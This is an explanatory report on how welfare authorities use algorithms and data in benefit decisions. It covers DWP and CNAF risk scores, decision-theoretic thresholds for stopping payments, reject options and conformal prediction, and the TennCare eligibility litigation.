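DWP has published no accuracy figures for this tool. During development, the team tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters. It passed, but such a small test is weak evidence of how well it handles 25,000 letters a day. After launch, staff checked its output by hand every day, but if they read only the letters it had picked out, they would not have found the ones it missed. DWP also says it strips out protected characteristics, which in British law include disability, yet mental health is one of the themes the tool looks for. The record doesn't explain how the tool does both.

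Neither tool can help Mr A, because he hasn't written. A program could infer from his silence and his diagnosis that he might be unwell, but that would use more of his data.

Inference intrudes most on privacy, because it can produce a guess about health conditions that people never chose to disclose. Article 9 of the GDPR, which applies in both the EU and Britain, bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. One exception is explicit consent, but people can't consent very freely when they depend on the authority for their income. Authorities can instead rely on social security law or on a substantial public interest. In Britain, Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use health data to protect the economic well-being of adults who are less able to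 protect it themselves because of illness or disability. An organisation can do this only if it can't obtain consent or has a good reason not to seek it.

An authority can therefore lawfully act on Mr A's illness, but it must not use more data than it needs. Storing "phone, don't write" without the diagnosis would often be enough. A simple program that did this might also avoid the stricter British rules on automated decisions that use health data.

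### When a flag counts against the person

Information that could show someone needs extra care can also lead an authority to suspect them. CNAF, the French family benefits fund, uses a risk score to help choose which claimants to investigate. It pays more than €108 billion a year to 13.8 million households, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026).

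La Quadrature du Net's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024) explains that software analyses household data every month and gives each household a score, with scores closer to 1 meaning a higher estimated risk of overpayment. The French digital rights group obtained the 2011 and 2014 versions of the code in 2023, with some criteria blacked out. Its lawyer said in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that the code targeted people receiving AAH, the allowance for disabled adults. In the group's simulations, a household's score rose as its signs of hardship accumulated. This can happen unintentionally, because people make more mistakes when a benefit has complicated rules, and a program built to find overpayments will then rate everyone who receives that benefit as riskier.

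An investigation can be hard on people even if it finds nothing. Officials may visit the home, demand personal documents, question neighbours and suspend payments, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, including the disability association APF France handicap, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, over its refusal to withdraw the score. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined the case and called for the court to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. Génération-NT reports that France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, advised that there seemed to be a presumption of indirect discrimination.

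CNAF describes the score as an aid to finding large, repeated overpayments. Clubic reports that a human decides whether to open an investigation, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 used the score. That could still be almost 315,000 checks, and many of the others were probably routine data comparisons that claimants never noticed.

CNAF began using a new version in January 2026 and published its source code. The new version looks for expected overpayments of more than €600 over six months and reportedly leaves out nationality and address. La Quadrature du Net says CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects in a 2025 study, and told the court that the study covered both the old and new versions (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026, but the group mentioned no ruling when it wrote about a similar tool in July.

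That tool is a model that France Travail, the state employment agency, was testing to select jobseekers for checks on whether they were looking for work. According to La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026), the model was trained on 60,000 past checks and uses 26 variables, including past failures such as missed appointments. A missed appointment could equally be a reason to phone the person and ask whether they are ill.

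Correcting a mistake can look suspicious too. French claimants of some benefits now receive declarations with their income already filled in. According to ethics committee minutes published by CNAF (2025), households that had lowered this figure by €150 in at least two declarations were 2.9 times as likely to fall into the group the model targets. Such corrections are rare and usually wrong, according to the minutes, but people who correct a real error end up in the same category. People will learn not to reply if an authority asks them to check its data and then treats their corrections as a warning sign.

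In June 2026, France's Constitutional Council approved a law allowing authorities to suspend benefits when they seriously suspect fraud, provided this doesn't compromise essential health care, according to Public Sénat's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi*. In Britain, Big Issue reports that an internal DWP assessment found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in a fraud-detection program, and that the program showed bias on age, disability and nationality.

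An authority can reduce the risk by keeping care flags out of its fraud models and letting a flag trigger only steps that protect the person, such as a call or a hold. Even with disability removed from the model, missed appointments or low income can act as proxies for it, so the authority also has to measure whether the score selects too many disabled people. That requires holding some data on disability for that purpose alone.

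### Extra care for some or safeguards for everyone

DWP mostly reserves extra care for people it has identified as vulnerable. In a UK Parliament transcript, a DWP witness tells MPs about the department's "layers of support" for these claimants. This approach makes most sense when help is scarce or has to fit the person. Staff can't prioritise all of 2 million messages, and visiting everyone who misses a deadline at home would be wasteful and often unwelcome. Someone with several serious problems needs an official who understands their circumstances, which a standard procedure can't provide.

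The alternative is to give everyone the same protection before a harmful decision. An authority could, for example, always try at least two ways of reaching a person before stopping a payment over a missing form. It would not need people to disclose an illness or software to infer one, and it would not create a new list of vulnerable people that a fraud team could use. The rule would protect even someone who fell ill last week.

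Phoning everyone costs less for each extra ill person reached when flags miss many people, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10,000 people miss a deadline and 1,000 of them are too ill to reply, and that each call costs £10. A good flag identifies 800 of the ill people, along with 800 false alarms. Phoning everyone would then take 8,400 more calls than phoning only those flagged and reach the other 200 ill people, at 42 calls or £420 each. A poor flag identifies only 300, along with 300 false alarms. Phoning everyone would then take 9,400 more calls but reach another 700 ill people, at about 13 calls or £134 each. Unanswered calls would raise both costs, but even £420 could be worth paying to prevent an eviction.

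DWP has given little reason to assume its flags are good. It can't count the adjustments it makes, and it has published no accuracy figures for the tool that reads letters.

Universal safeguards take staff time, delay decisions and let some payments continue to people who no longer qualify. The standard step may also be wrong for some people. CPAG cites a finding by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute that 75 per cent of people who have had mental health problems have serious difficulty with at least one common way of communicating, such as using the phone or opening post. Phone calls won't help people who can't face using the phone, so the authority needs a second method and a way to record which method each person prefers. An authority on a fixed budget might also pay for the calls by cutting specialist help.

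An authority faces the same choice when it decides whom to investigate. According to minutes published by CNAF (2025), participants at its November 2025 ethics meeting noted that the Council of Europe had been urging governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models. They said this would mean selecting people at random or justifying any targeting very rigorously. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would have required random selection unless there were signs of fraud. Random checks spread the burden fairly but would probably find fewer overpayments for the same number of investigations.

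To protect people from wrong decisions, it is probably better to give everyone the cheap, basic steps and use flags to decide who gets expensive help and whom staff contact first. A system should never skip a basic step because someone has no flag. A flag is also not enough by itself, since many of the people whose cases DWP closed during the move to Universal Credit had already qualified for extra support.

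## When is the evidence too thin to decide?

A flag on Mr A's file can show that he is ill, but not whether the authority knows enough to stop his payment. To calculate that using decision theory, the authority must estimate how likely he is to still be entitled, judge how bad each kind of mistake would be, and know the cost of finding out more. All the figures for Mr A below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

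### The threshold for stopping a payment

Let p be the probability that Mr A is still entitled, given everything on his file. If the authority stops the payment of someone who is entitled, the loss is L_stop. If it goes on paying someone who is not entitled, the loss is L_pay. The loss from a correct decision is zero.

Stopping does harm only if he is entitled, so its expected loss is p × L_stop. Continuing to pay has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_pay. Stopping therefore has the lower expected loss only when p is below L_pay / (L_pay + L_stop).

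Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat someone who may not be ill. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) derives an equivalent threshold for choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. He traces this kind of analysis to papers by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980.

Suppose a wrongful stop causes Mr A 100 units of harm and a wrongful payment costs the public 10. Stopping his money then has the lower expected loss if p, the probability that he is entitled to it, is below a threshold of 10/110, or 0.091. If p is 0.08 based on his file, stopping has an expected loss of 8.0 and continuing to pay has one of 9.2. On the file alone, stopping is slightly better, even though a wrongful stop is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment.

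The probability of entitlement below which payments should stop depends mainly on how bad a wrongful stop is compared with a wrongful payment. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful stop is 100 times as bad, it is about 0.01. Software cannot work out that ratio from data, so somebody has to choose it and defend it. An authority that never discusses the ratio still commits itself to a range by how it treats claimants. For example, if 8 per cent of the people who miss a deadline are entitled, stopping all their payments is better than paying them all only if a wrongful stop is less than 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

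The estimate of p only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. Manski criticises medical researchers for judging predictions by mean square error, which averages the squared gaps between estimated and true probabilities without considering the decision. If Mr A's true p were 0.12, an estimate of 0.5 would be badly wrong but harmless, because the authority would rightly go on paying him. An estimate of 0.08 would be much closer, but he would lose his income.

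### What a phone call is worth

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning a fact before deciding. A fact is worth seeking if its value is greater than the cost of getting it. To calculate the value, the authority finds the best decision for each possible answer, averages the resulting losses according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts that average from the expected loss of deciding now. Manski shows that free information can never make the expected result worse, since the decision-maker can ignore it. Information has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same decision.

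A phone call to Mr A costs 1 unit and, if he answers, settles whether he is entitled. People who are still entitled are often ill, so only 30 per cent of them answer, compared with 60 per cent of those who are no longer entitled. The authority has four options.

| What the authority does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on without asking | 0.92 × 10 | 9.2 |
| Stops at once | 0.08 × 100 | 8.0 |
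| Phones, and stops if nobody answers | 1 + (0.08 × 0.7 × 100) | 6.6 |
| Phones, and pays on if nobody answers | 1 + (0.92 × 0.4 × 10) | 4.68 |

Phoning, then continuing to pay if there is no response, is the best of the four options. Its expected loss is 3.68 before counting the cost of the call, compared with 8.0 for stopping payment at once. The authority should therefore make the call if it costs less than the difference, 4.32 units.

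Mr A's silence counts in favour of paying him, which may seem odd, since the authority was inclined to stop the payment before it phoned. Among 1,000 people in his position, 80 are entitled, and 56 of those don't answer. Of the 920 who aren't entitled, 368 don't answer. So 56 of the 424 people who don't answer, or 13 per cent, are entitled. Silence therefore raises p from 0.08 to 0.13, which is above the threshold of 0.091.

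Most of the silent people are still not entitled. The authority pays them all because stopping the payments would do 5,600 units of harm to the 56 who are entitled, while paying everyone wastes 3,680 units on the 368 who are not.

Seventy per cent of entitled people are silent, but only 13 per cent of silent people are entitled, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Manski similarly complains that researchers often report what share of ill people test positive, when a doctor with a positive result needs to know what share of people who test positive are ill.

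The result depends heavily on how many entitled people answer the phone. If 70 per cent of them answered instead of 30 per cent, only 24 would be silent, along with the same 368 people who are not entitled. The chance that a silent person was entitled would fall to 6 per cent, below the threshold, so the authority should stop the payment after an unanswered call. That policy would have an expected loss of 3.4. With the other figures unchanged, stopping the payment after an unanswered call becomes the better choice once more than 54 per cent of entitled people answer.

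An authority would have to measure these rates. It could phone a sample of people and then check, for example through a visit or a doctor's report, whether those who didn't answer were entitled. If it instead assumes that people who don't answer have something to hide, it is in effect using the second set of figures without checking them.

With the original response rates, the best course for other values of p is as follows.

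| Chance that the person is entitled | Cheapest course |
|---|---|
| Below 0.033 | Stop without phoning |
| 0.033 to 0.054 | Phone, and stop if nobody answers |
| 0.054 to 0.833 | Phone, and pay on if nobody answers |
| Above 0.833 | Pay on without phoning |

A question that takes little effort to ask is worth asking across most of the range, including many cases far from the threshold of 0.091. The range narrows if the authority has too few staff to make every worthwhile call, because phoning one person then means not phoning another. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which caseworkers can override a standard rule only a limited number of times. The best policy is to use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected benefit of saving it for later.

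People who decide for themselves how much information to gather tend to gather too little. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, paid online participants to guess whether candidates had scored above a set mark in a maths and science test. Participants knew each candidate's gender and how many men and women in the group had passed the mark. They could buy up to five imperfect clues about each candidate for 5 cents each. They bought none in nearly a quarter of cases, and the median was two, although someone weighing the evidence correctly would always have bought at least three.

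Participants who could choose how many clues to see were wrong 25 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who had to see all five. Those whose first impressions relied most on stereotypes were the least likely to look further, and good candidates from weaker groups were especially likely to be misjudged. A guessing game for small bonuses is very different from the work of a benefits office. But like a good candidate from a weaker group, an entitled person who hasn't returned a form is an exception in a group that mostly isn't entitled. That is a good reason not to let an official's first impression determine whether to phone the person.

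### When a model should decline to predict

Most machine-learning models make a prediction for every case, however doubtful. A reject option lets a model abstain. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who set out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that under this rule, the model abstains when the expected loss of its best available decision is greater than the loss assigned to abstaining.

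The best decision in Mr A's case, based on the file alone, is to stop, with an expected loss of 8.0. If handing his case to someone else would bring a loss of 5, including the harm from any mistakes that person makes, the model should abstain.

Many accounts of the rule treat all errors as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-outcome version, in which an error costs 1, abstaining costs c, and the model abstains whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, Mr A's probability of 0.08 falls outside the abstention range of 0.2 to 0.8, so the model would predict with 92 per cent confidence that he isn't entitled. With his losses of 100 and 10, and a cost of 5 for abstaining, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.5 and his case falls inside it. An authority that buys a model with a standard confidence cut-off may therefore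 get a reject option that never protects the people whom errors would hurt most.

The loss from abstaining can be hard to state in the same units as the harm from an eviction. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. The authority can cap the average loss on the cases the model decides and let it decide as many as possible, or it can fix the share of cases the model must decide and make the average loss as low as possible. They prove that the best strategy under all three approaches is for the model to decide the cases with a low expected loss and abstain on the rest, with only the cut-off changing.

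Chow's rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that when they contain errors, separate cut-offs for each outcome give a better trade-off between errors and abstentions. For a benefits authority, that would mean requiring stronger evidence before a model predicts "not entitled" than before it predicts "entitled". Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that abstentions may also fall unevenly on different groups.

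Chow's rule also assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining and ignores what happens next, but the phone call was worth making because of what Mr A might say. A system that has to choose between several questions needs a method for comparing them.

### Choosing the next question

Active feature acquisition is a family of methods for choosing which facts to collect about each person, in what order, and when to stop. (A feature is any fact a model uses as input.) An ordinary form asks everyone the same questions, whereas these methods choose each question in the light of the answers so far. Drawing on the general account by Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, a simple version for a benefits decision would work like this:

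1. Estimate p from the facts already known.
2. For each question that remains, list the possible answers and how likely each one is. Work out the best decision after each answer, and so the value of asking. Subtract the cost of the question.
3. If no question is worth more than it costs, stop and make the decision with the lower expected loss.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest net value, update p using Bayes' rule, and go back to step 2.

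Suppose the authority could also write to Mr A's doctor. The letter costs 2 units, and the doctor replies 60 per cent of the time, whether or not Mr A is entitled. A reply settles whether he is. At the start, the letter would cut the expected loss from 8.0 to 3.2, a gain of 4.8, or 2.8 after its cost. The phone call has a larger net gain, 3.32, so it comes first.

If Mr A doesn't answer, p rises to 0.13 and the best decision is to keep paying, with an expected loss of 8.68. The letter to the doctor is now worth 5.2, or 3.2 after its cost, so the system sends it. If the doctor doesn't reply either, the authority keeps paying. The whole plan has an expected loss of 3.32, compared with 4.68 for the call alone and 3.87 for writing to the doctor first and phoning only if there is no reply. Calling first is better because the call is cheaper and often makes the letter unnecessary.

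Looking only one question ahead can undervalue a question whose answer is needed later. The answer to "Who is treating you?" would reveal little about whether Mr A is entitled, so step 2 would give the question almost no value. But if the file doesn't name his doctor, the authority needs the answer before it can send the letter. Aronsson and colleagues note that finding the best complete sequence is often computationally intractable, so approximations that look one step ahead are common.

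*When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (2026) tests a partial remedy. At each step, the method scores pairs of facts as well as single facts, and can then ask for one fact from a promising pair. An authority with only a few possible questions could avoid the problem by working out every sequence of questions in advance.

Researchers have also applied these methods to questionnaires. *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) gives the example of an automated psychological assessment, in which a long survey tires people and may make their answers less accurate. The system should therefore take into account the effort of answering each question, which for someone with a severe mental illness could be a much greater burden than the official's time. The designer also decides how much weight to give accuracy. In medicine, where the stakes are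 high, *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) suggests allowing many questions and setting a low penalty for each. That is reasonable for benefits too, provided that the authority keeps paying them while it asks.

The main obstacle is a lack of suitable training data. To learn what each question would have revealed, most of the methods that Aronsson and colleagues survey need past cases in which every fact and the correct outcome are known. A benefits authority rarely has such cases, because it knows what people wrote on their forms but not what those who never replied would have said.

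### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual version, which can be added to almost any model.

The authority sets aside, say, 999 past cases with known outcomes that it didn't use to train the model. It scores each case by how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. For a 95 per cent guarantee, it takes the 950th lowest score as its cut-off. For a new case, it scores every possible answer the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

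With p at 0.08, "entitled" scores 0.92 for Mr A and "not entitled" scores 0.08. Answers that score above the cut-off are dropped. If the cut-off is 0.94, both answers stay in the set and the system has to look further. If it is 0.90, only "not entitled" remains and the system treats his case as clear.

On average over many cases, the set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at least 95 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce more sets that contain both answers. The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that the order of the cases makes no difference. A change in the rules or a sudden influx of people moving from an older benefit could break that condition.

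A system can meet a guarantee of average accuracy while giving every entitled person the wrong answer. If 8 per cent of people are entitled, a system that answers "not entitled" for everyone is right 92 per cent of the time, which meets a 90 per cent guarantee.

The error rate among clear cases also differs from the overall rate. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) study yes-or-no decisions in which the system accepts only sets with a single answer. A set containing both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the other sets. Suppose that a system with a 95 per cent guarantee handles 10,000 cases, and that 6,000 sets contain both answers and none is empty. About 500 cases are errors, all among the 4,000 that the system treated as clear, which gives those cases an error rate of 12.5 per cent. An authority that stopped payments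 automatically in clear cases would be wrong far more often than "95 per cent" suggests.

Few cases might be clear enough for an automated system to decide. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested one simple method on a small dataset and found that no setting produced a single answer in more than about 40 per cent of cases.

The guarantee also does not apply to Mr A individually. Hullman and colleagues note that published work sometimes wrongly describes conformal prediction as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without producing degenerate sets, such as sets that include every answer and so give the authority no information. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that coverage "can be unacceptably poor for individual predictions"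 and proposes a version that adapts to the model's confidence.

The most useful variant for benefits sets a separate guarantee for each category, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe. An authority could require the set to include "entitled" for at least 95 per cent of people who are entitled. This directly limits wrongful stops, but it requires a good sample of people known to be entitled, including some who didn't reply.

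### When the decisive fact is missing from the data

All these methods start from the facts a model has been given, so a model can be confident and wrong about someone because it lacks the fact that matters. If 10,000 people have missed a deadline and each has an estimated p of 0.02, then under the table of ranges the authority should stop all their payments without phoning. In this example, 200 of them are entitled, so the estimate is exactly right on average.

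Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 were in hospital when the form was due, and that 90 of them are entitled. Then p is 0.9 for the people in hospital and about 0.011 for everyone else, but the model has no data on hospital stays, so it gives everyone the same score. Chow's rule therefore doesn't abstain, conformal prediction may well return a single answer, and active feature acquisition can't ask about hospital stays because that question isn't on its list. The authority then stops payments to the 90 people in hospital who are entitled to them.

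Researchers on abstention distinguish cases where the known facts fit more than one outcome from cases unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, gives missing features as one reason outcomes overlap, and points out that more examples of the same kind won't remove the overlap. In the hospital example, the overlap is too slight to trigger abstention. A check for unusual cases won't find the patients either, because on paper they look just like other people who didn't reply.

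If checking hospital records cost 0.1 units per person, checking the whole group would cost 1,000 units. It would prevent 9,000 units of harm from wrongful stops, but lead to 100 units of wrongful payments to the ten patients who aren't entitled. However, the check can only happen if somebody first thinks of hospital stays.

Recent research examines when a new kind of fact is worth collecting. *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?* (2026) proposes measuring how much more precisely an outcome can be predicted when costly facts are added to cheap ones, such as blood tests added to a physical examination in diabetes screening. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with cash grants in rural India, in which small entrepreneurs ranked one another's business skills. Targeting grants with these rankings increased average welfare by 3 per cent compared with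 using only the standard data, and cut the probability of doing harm by a third. The entrepreneurs knew things about one another that weren't in the standard data, as a relative or support worker might about Mr A.

More data may still be a poor use of money. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) compare the benefits of better data and other improvements, using records from German employment services and a cash transfer programme in Ethiopia. They conclude that the best investment depends on the programme's current state. In their initial, simplified theoretical model, a programme that can serve only a few people gains far more by expanding than by predicting better. By the same reasoning, an authority with three people making calls might do better to hire a fourth than to refine its estimate of p.

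The authority's own past decisions can also make the estimates wrong. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, describe "selective labels", which arise when a decision prevents anyone from observing what would otherwise have happened. If the authority stops paying someone who hasn't replied and never hears from them again, it doesn't find out whether they were entitled to the money.

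Suppose the authority records everyone who does not answer the phone as not entitled. Of the 1,000 people in Mr A's position, 80 were entitled but only 24 of those answered, so the records would show 24 entitled people, or 2.4 per cent. A new model trained on those records would estimate p at 0.024, below the 0.033 at which a call becomes worthwhile. The authority would stop phoning people like Mr A because of its own earlier mistakes, and the model would appear accurate when tested against the same records.

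A fixed legal trigger doesn't depend on p. A rule could require a call before any payment stops if the file shows either a hospital admission or a severe mental illness together with a missed deadline. The call would happen even if the model's confidence were 98 per cent. A court or an auditor can check whether the authority obeyed the rule without understanding the model, provided that the rule is clear enough. The Upper Tribunal doubted that several of the triggers in the sickness benefits case were.

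But a rule based on the file, like a flag, fails if nobody has recorded the hospital admission. It also treats different cases the same way, so some people will get calls that make no difference. Calling everyone would avoid the problem of missing records, but phoning all 10,000 people with a p of 0.02 would cost 10,000 units. If 30 per cent of the 200 entitled people answered, the calls would prevent 6,000 units of harm, so on these figures they wouldn't be worth making. They would be if the true p were above 0.033, and an authority whose records undercount entitled people can't easily tell whether it is. A legislature might also require the calls, whatever the calculation shows, because it thinks people should be heard before they lose their income.

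An authority can use both rules and a model to trigger calls. The model can add calls for people no rule covers, such as someone with no recorded illness whose circumstances are unusual. It should not be able to cancel a call a rule requires, since it may be confident only because it lacks information the call would reveal.

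## When should a system search existing records instead of asking the person?

The calculation for Mr A counted a phone call as a loss of 1 unit, which left out his effort in answering. A written request may also require him to find bank statements and get a doctor's note. If the authority checks its own records instead, it takes on that work, and it often already has the information.

### What requests cost the people who get them

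*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) describes the case of Jane, a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. DWP has treated her as unfit for any work-related activity since 2018, when it also learned that she had once attempted suicide. In August 2024 it began reviewing her Universal Credit claim. Her distress led her to attempt suicide again, and her GP told DWP that she was a suicide risk. DWP looked at rent from her lodger and service charges on her flat, and ended the review in July 2025 by demanding nearly £2,000. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints that DWP has not resolved, found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the service charges.

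DWP opened a second review less than three months later. It should leave at least six months between reviews, so it apologised and restarted the review in March 2026. That review ended on 20 May, and DWP opened another on 12 November. A week later the examiner upheld Jane's complaint that DWP had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team, and DWP told her that she would face no more reviews.

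DWP could hardly have learned about a lodger's rent without asking, and the first review did lead to a repayment demand. But DWP already had her medical history and the date of her last review on file, and a program that compared two dates would have blocked both early reviews.

Systems sometimes require a person to complete a step rather than supply a missing fact. Universal Credit claimants must normally accept a "claimant commitment", a statement of what DWP expects of them, usually by completing a task in their online account. CPAG's *You reap what you code* reports that DWP refused 6 per cent of claims in 2022 because the claimant had not accepted one. The figure doesn't show how many of those claimants were ill, but the step applies even to people whose health rules out any work-related activity. One lone parent who couldn't use a computer phoned DWP twice to say she couldn't get into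 her account. Neither official offered to take her agreement over the phone, although the regulations allow it.

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, to work or do similar activities for 80 hours a month and to report it, at first only through a website. Anyone who failed to meet the requirement for three months in a year lost coverage until the next January. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

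In a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. They found that more than 95 per cent of the people targeted by Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. A third of those subject to it had not heard of it, and employment did not rise. Arkansas had used data it already held to excuse many people from reporting, so the people who lost coverage were those whose records had not settled whether they met the requirement or were exempt.

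### How a Medicaid renewal should work

States run Medicaid under federal rules and must normally check once a year that each person still qualifies. The rules require an own-records check first, which officials call an "ex parte" renewal. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The state collects recent data that it holds or can obtain, such as wage reports from employers, Social Security payments and food assistance files.
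2. It compares the data with the limits for each person, in their present category of cover and in any other that might fit.
3. If the data show that the person qualifies, it renews their cover and tells them which facts it relied on. They need to reply only if something is wrong.
4. If the data don't settle the matter, it sends a form with the known facts already filled in, and allows at least 30 days for a reply.
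5. Before it ends anyone's cover, it considers every other ground on which they might qualify, then gives notice and a right to appeal.
6. If the form arrives within 90 days after cover ends, it decides the case without a new application.

The rules on pre-filled forms and the 90-day period were written for people who qualify on income alone. States have had more leeway with people who qualify through age or disability, although many of these people would find a blank form harder to fill in.

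In step 2, the state has to check each person's eligibility separately, because children qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. If a family's income is too high for the mother but well within the limit for her two children, the records are enough to renew the children's cover at once. In 2023 CMS, which oversees Medicaid, found that many state systems were checking the household as a unit. If they couldn't renew everyone, they sent the family a form, and if nobody returned it, they ended the children's cover too.

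That September CMS announced that 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had reported the problem, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their cover back. The states had to stop ending cover for the people affected until they had fixed their systems. Families should never have lost cover for not replying, because the state already had the information it needed.

Universal Credit has a similar fault, according to a CPAG summary published by Ekklesia. The digital system can't verify one child separately from the others, so a family can lose the payments for all its children because of a problem with one child's documents.

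### A.M.C. v. Smith

The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee explains how Tennessee's check of its own records failed. The opinion followed a five-day trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action by people who had lost coverage under TennCare, the state's Medicaid program, which covers about 1.7 million people.

In 2019 the state introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by the consultancy Deloitte. TEDS applies business rules to data from state and federal agencies and can decide eligibility without human involvement. If someone qualifies based on that data, TEDS renews their cover, often overnight. Otherwise TennCare sends a renewal packet and, if necessary, a request for further documents. People who don't respond can lose their cover. Before the pandemic TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals a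 month, plus 200,000 rechecks prompted by new information.

The worst faults affected disabled people. Anyone who receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for disabled and older people with very little money, automatically qualifies for TennCare. Some people who have lost SSI also qualify, under special categories that ignore part of their income. TEDS did not reliably load the data that identified these groups. It put Michael Hill in the wrong category, counted too much of his income and began to end his coverage. TennCare confirmed his correct category in April 2020, 11 months after the termination notice.

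Carlissa Caudill had advanced lung disease and was receiving SSI, but TEDS failed to recognise that she was on SSI. TennCare sent her a questionnaire that asked about breast and cervical cancer but not about SSI, so she wrote her lung disease in the margin. She lost her cover for two months in 2019 and avoided treatment because she couldn't pay for it. After her lawyers wrote to TennCare, it looked at her SSI information and restored her cover.

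When TennCare moved its old files into TEDS, it falsely matched DiJuana Davis's family with another that had the same case number and merged the two. TEDS then sent her letters to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved, and by the time she got her coverage back, she was pregnant and couldn't have it. The court found that the surgery would have spared her significant complications.

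TennCare wanted proof of income for the father of Skai Anders, a child with spina bifida. Skai's mother told staff three times that he had moved out. More than three months after Skai's coverage ended, officials accepted that they didn't need his income and confirmed her mother's through an online data source.

Faith Grace, whose illnesses made it hard to collect her post, asked TennCare to phone or email if it needed more information. The official responsible for disability adjustments replied by post without phoning or emailing to say that a letter was coming. TEDS had no field for recording requests like hers, although TennCare could have added one.

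TennCare argued that TEDS was designed to check every eligibility category, and blamed bad data, staff mistakes and other defects. Judge Waverly Crenshaw held TennCare responsible for the errors of both the system and its workers. The agency knew that TEDS was overlooking categories disabled people relied on, and was slow to fix it. It did not add a question about past SSI to its forms until September 2023. He ruled that TennCare had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by denying disabled people coverage they were entitled to.

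The judge also found that TennCare had violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which entitles people to adequate notice and a fair chance to be heard before a state takes away their health cover. More than 179,000 people had received letters that cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the rule that applied to them. The letters also didn't tell people that they could appeal late if they had good cause, or that they had 90 days to send missing papers. TennCare said that people would delay if they knew this, but offered no persuasive evidence.

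TennCare closed appeals without a hearing if its lawyers saw no "valid factual dispute". It closed Samantha Turner's appeals for two of her children this way, although she had pointed out that the rest of the family qualified. It also would not excuse a late appeal merely because the person said the letter had never arrived.

The claimants lost on disability adjustments because they had undertaken to prove that TennCare had no system for granting them, and the judge found that one existed, "even if in name only". The official in charge had not granted any adjustments for renewals since at least 2020. The claim about in-person help failed because nobody had shown that anyone asked for it and didn't get it. So the ruling is strong authority against ignoring records, but weaker authority for a duty to ask in a form the person can use.

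Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals, and settled 74,629 of them, or 84 per cent, in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of those people may simply have sent in a missing document, but a search or a phone call before the decision might still have prevented many of the appeals. The figures also exclude people who never appealed.

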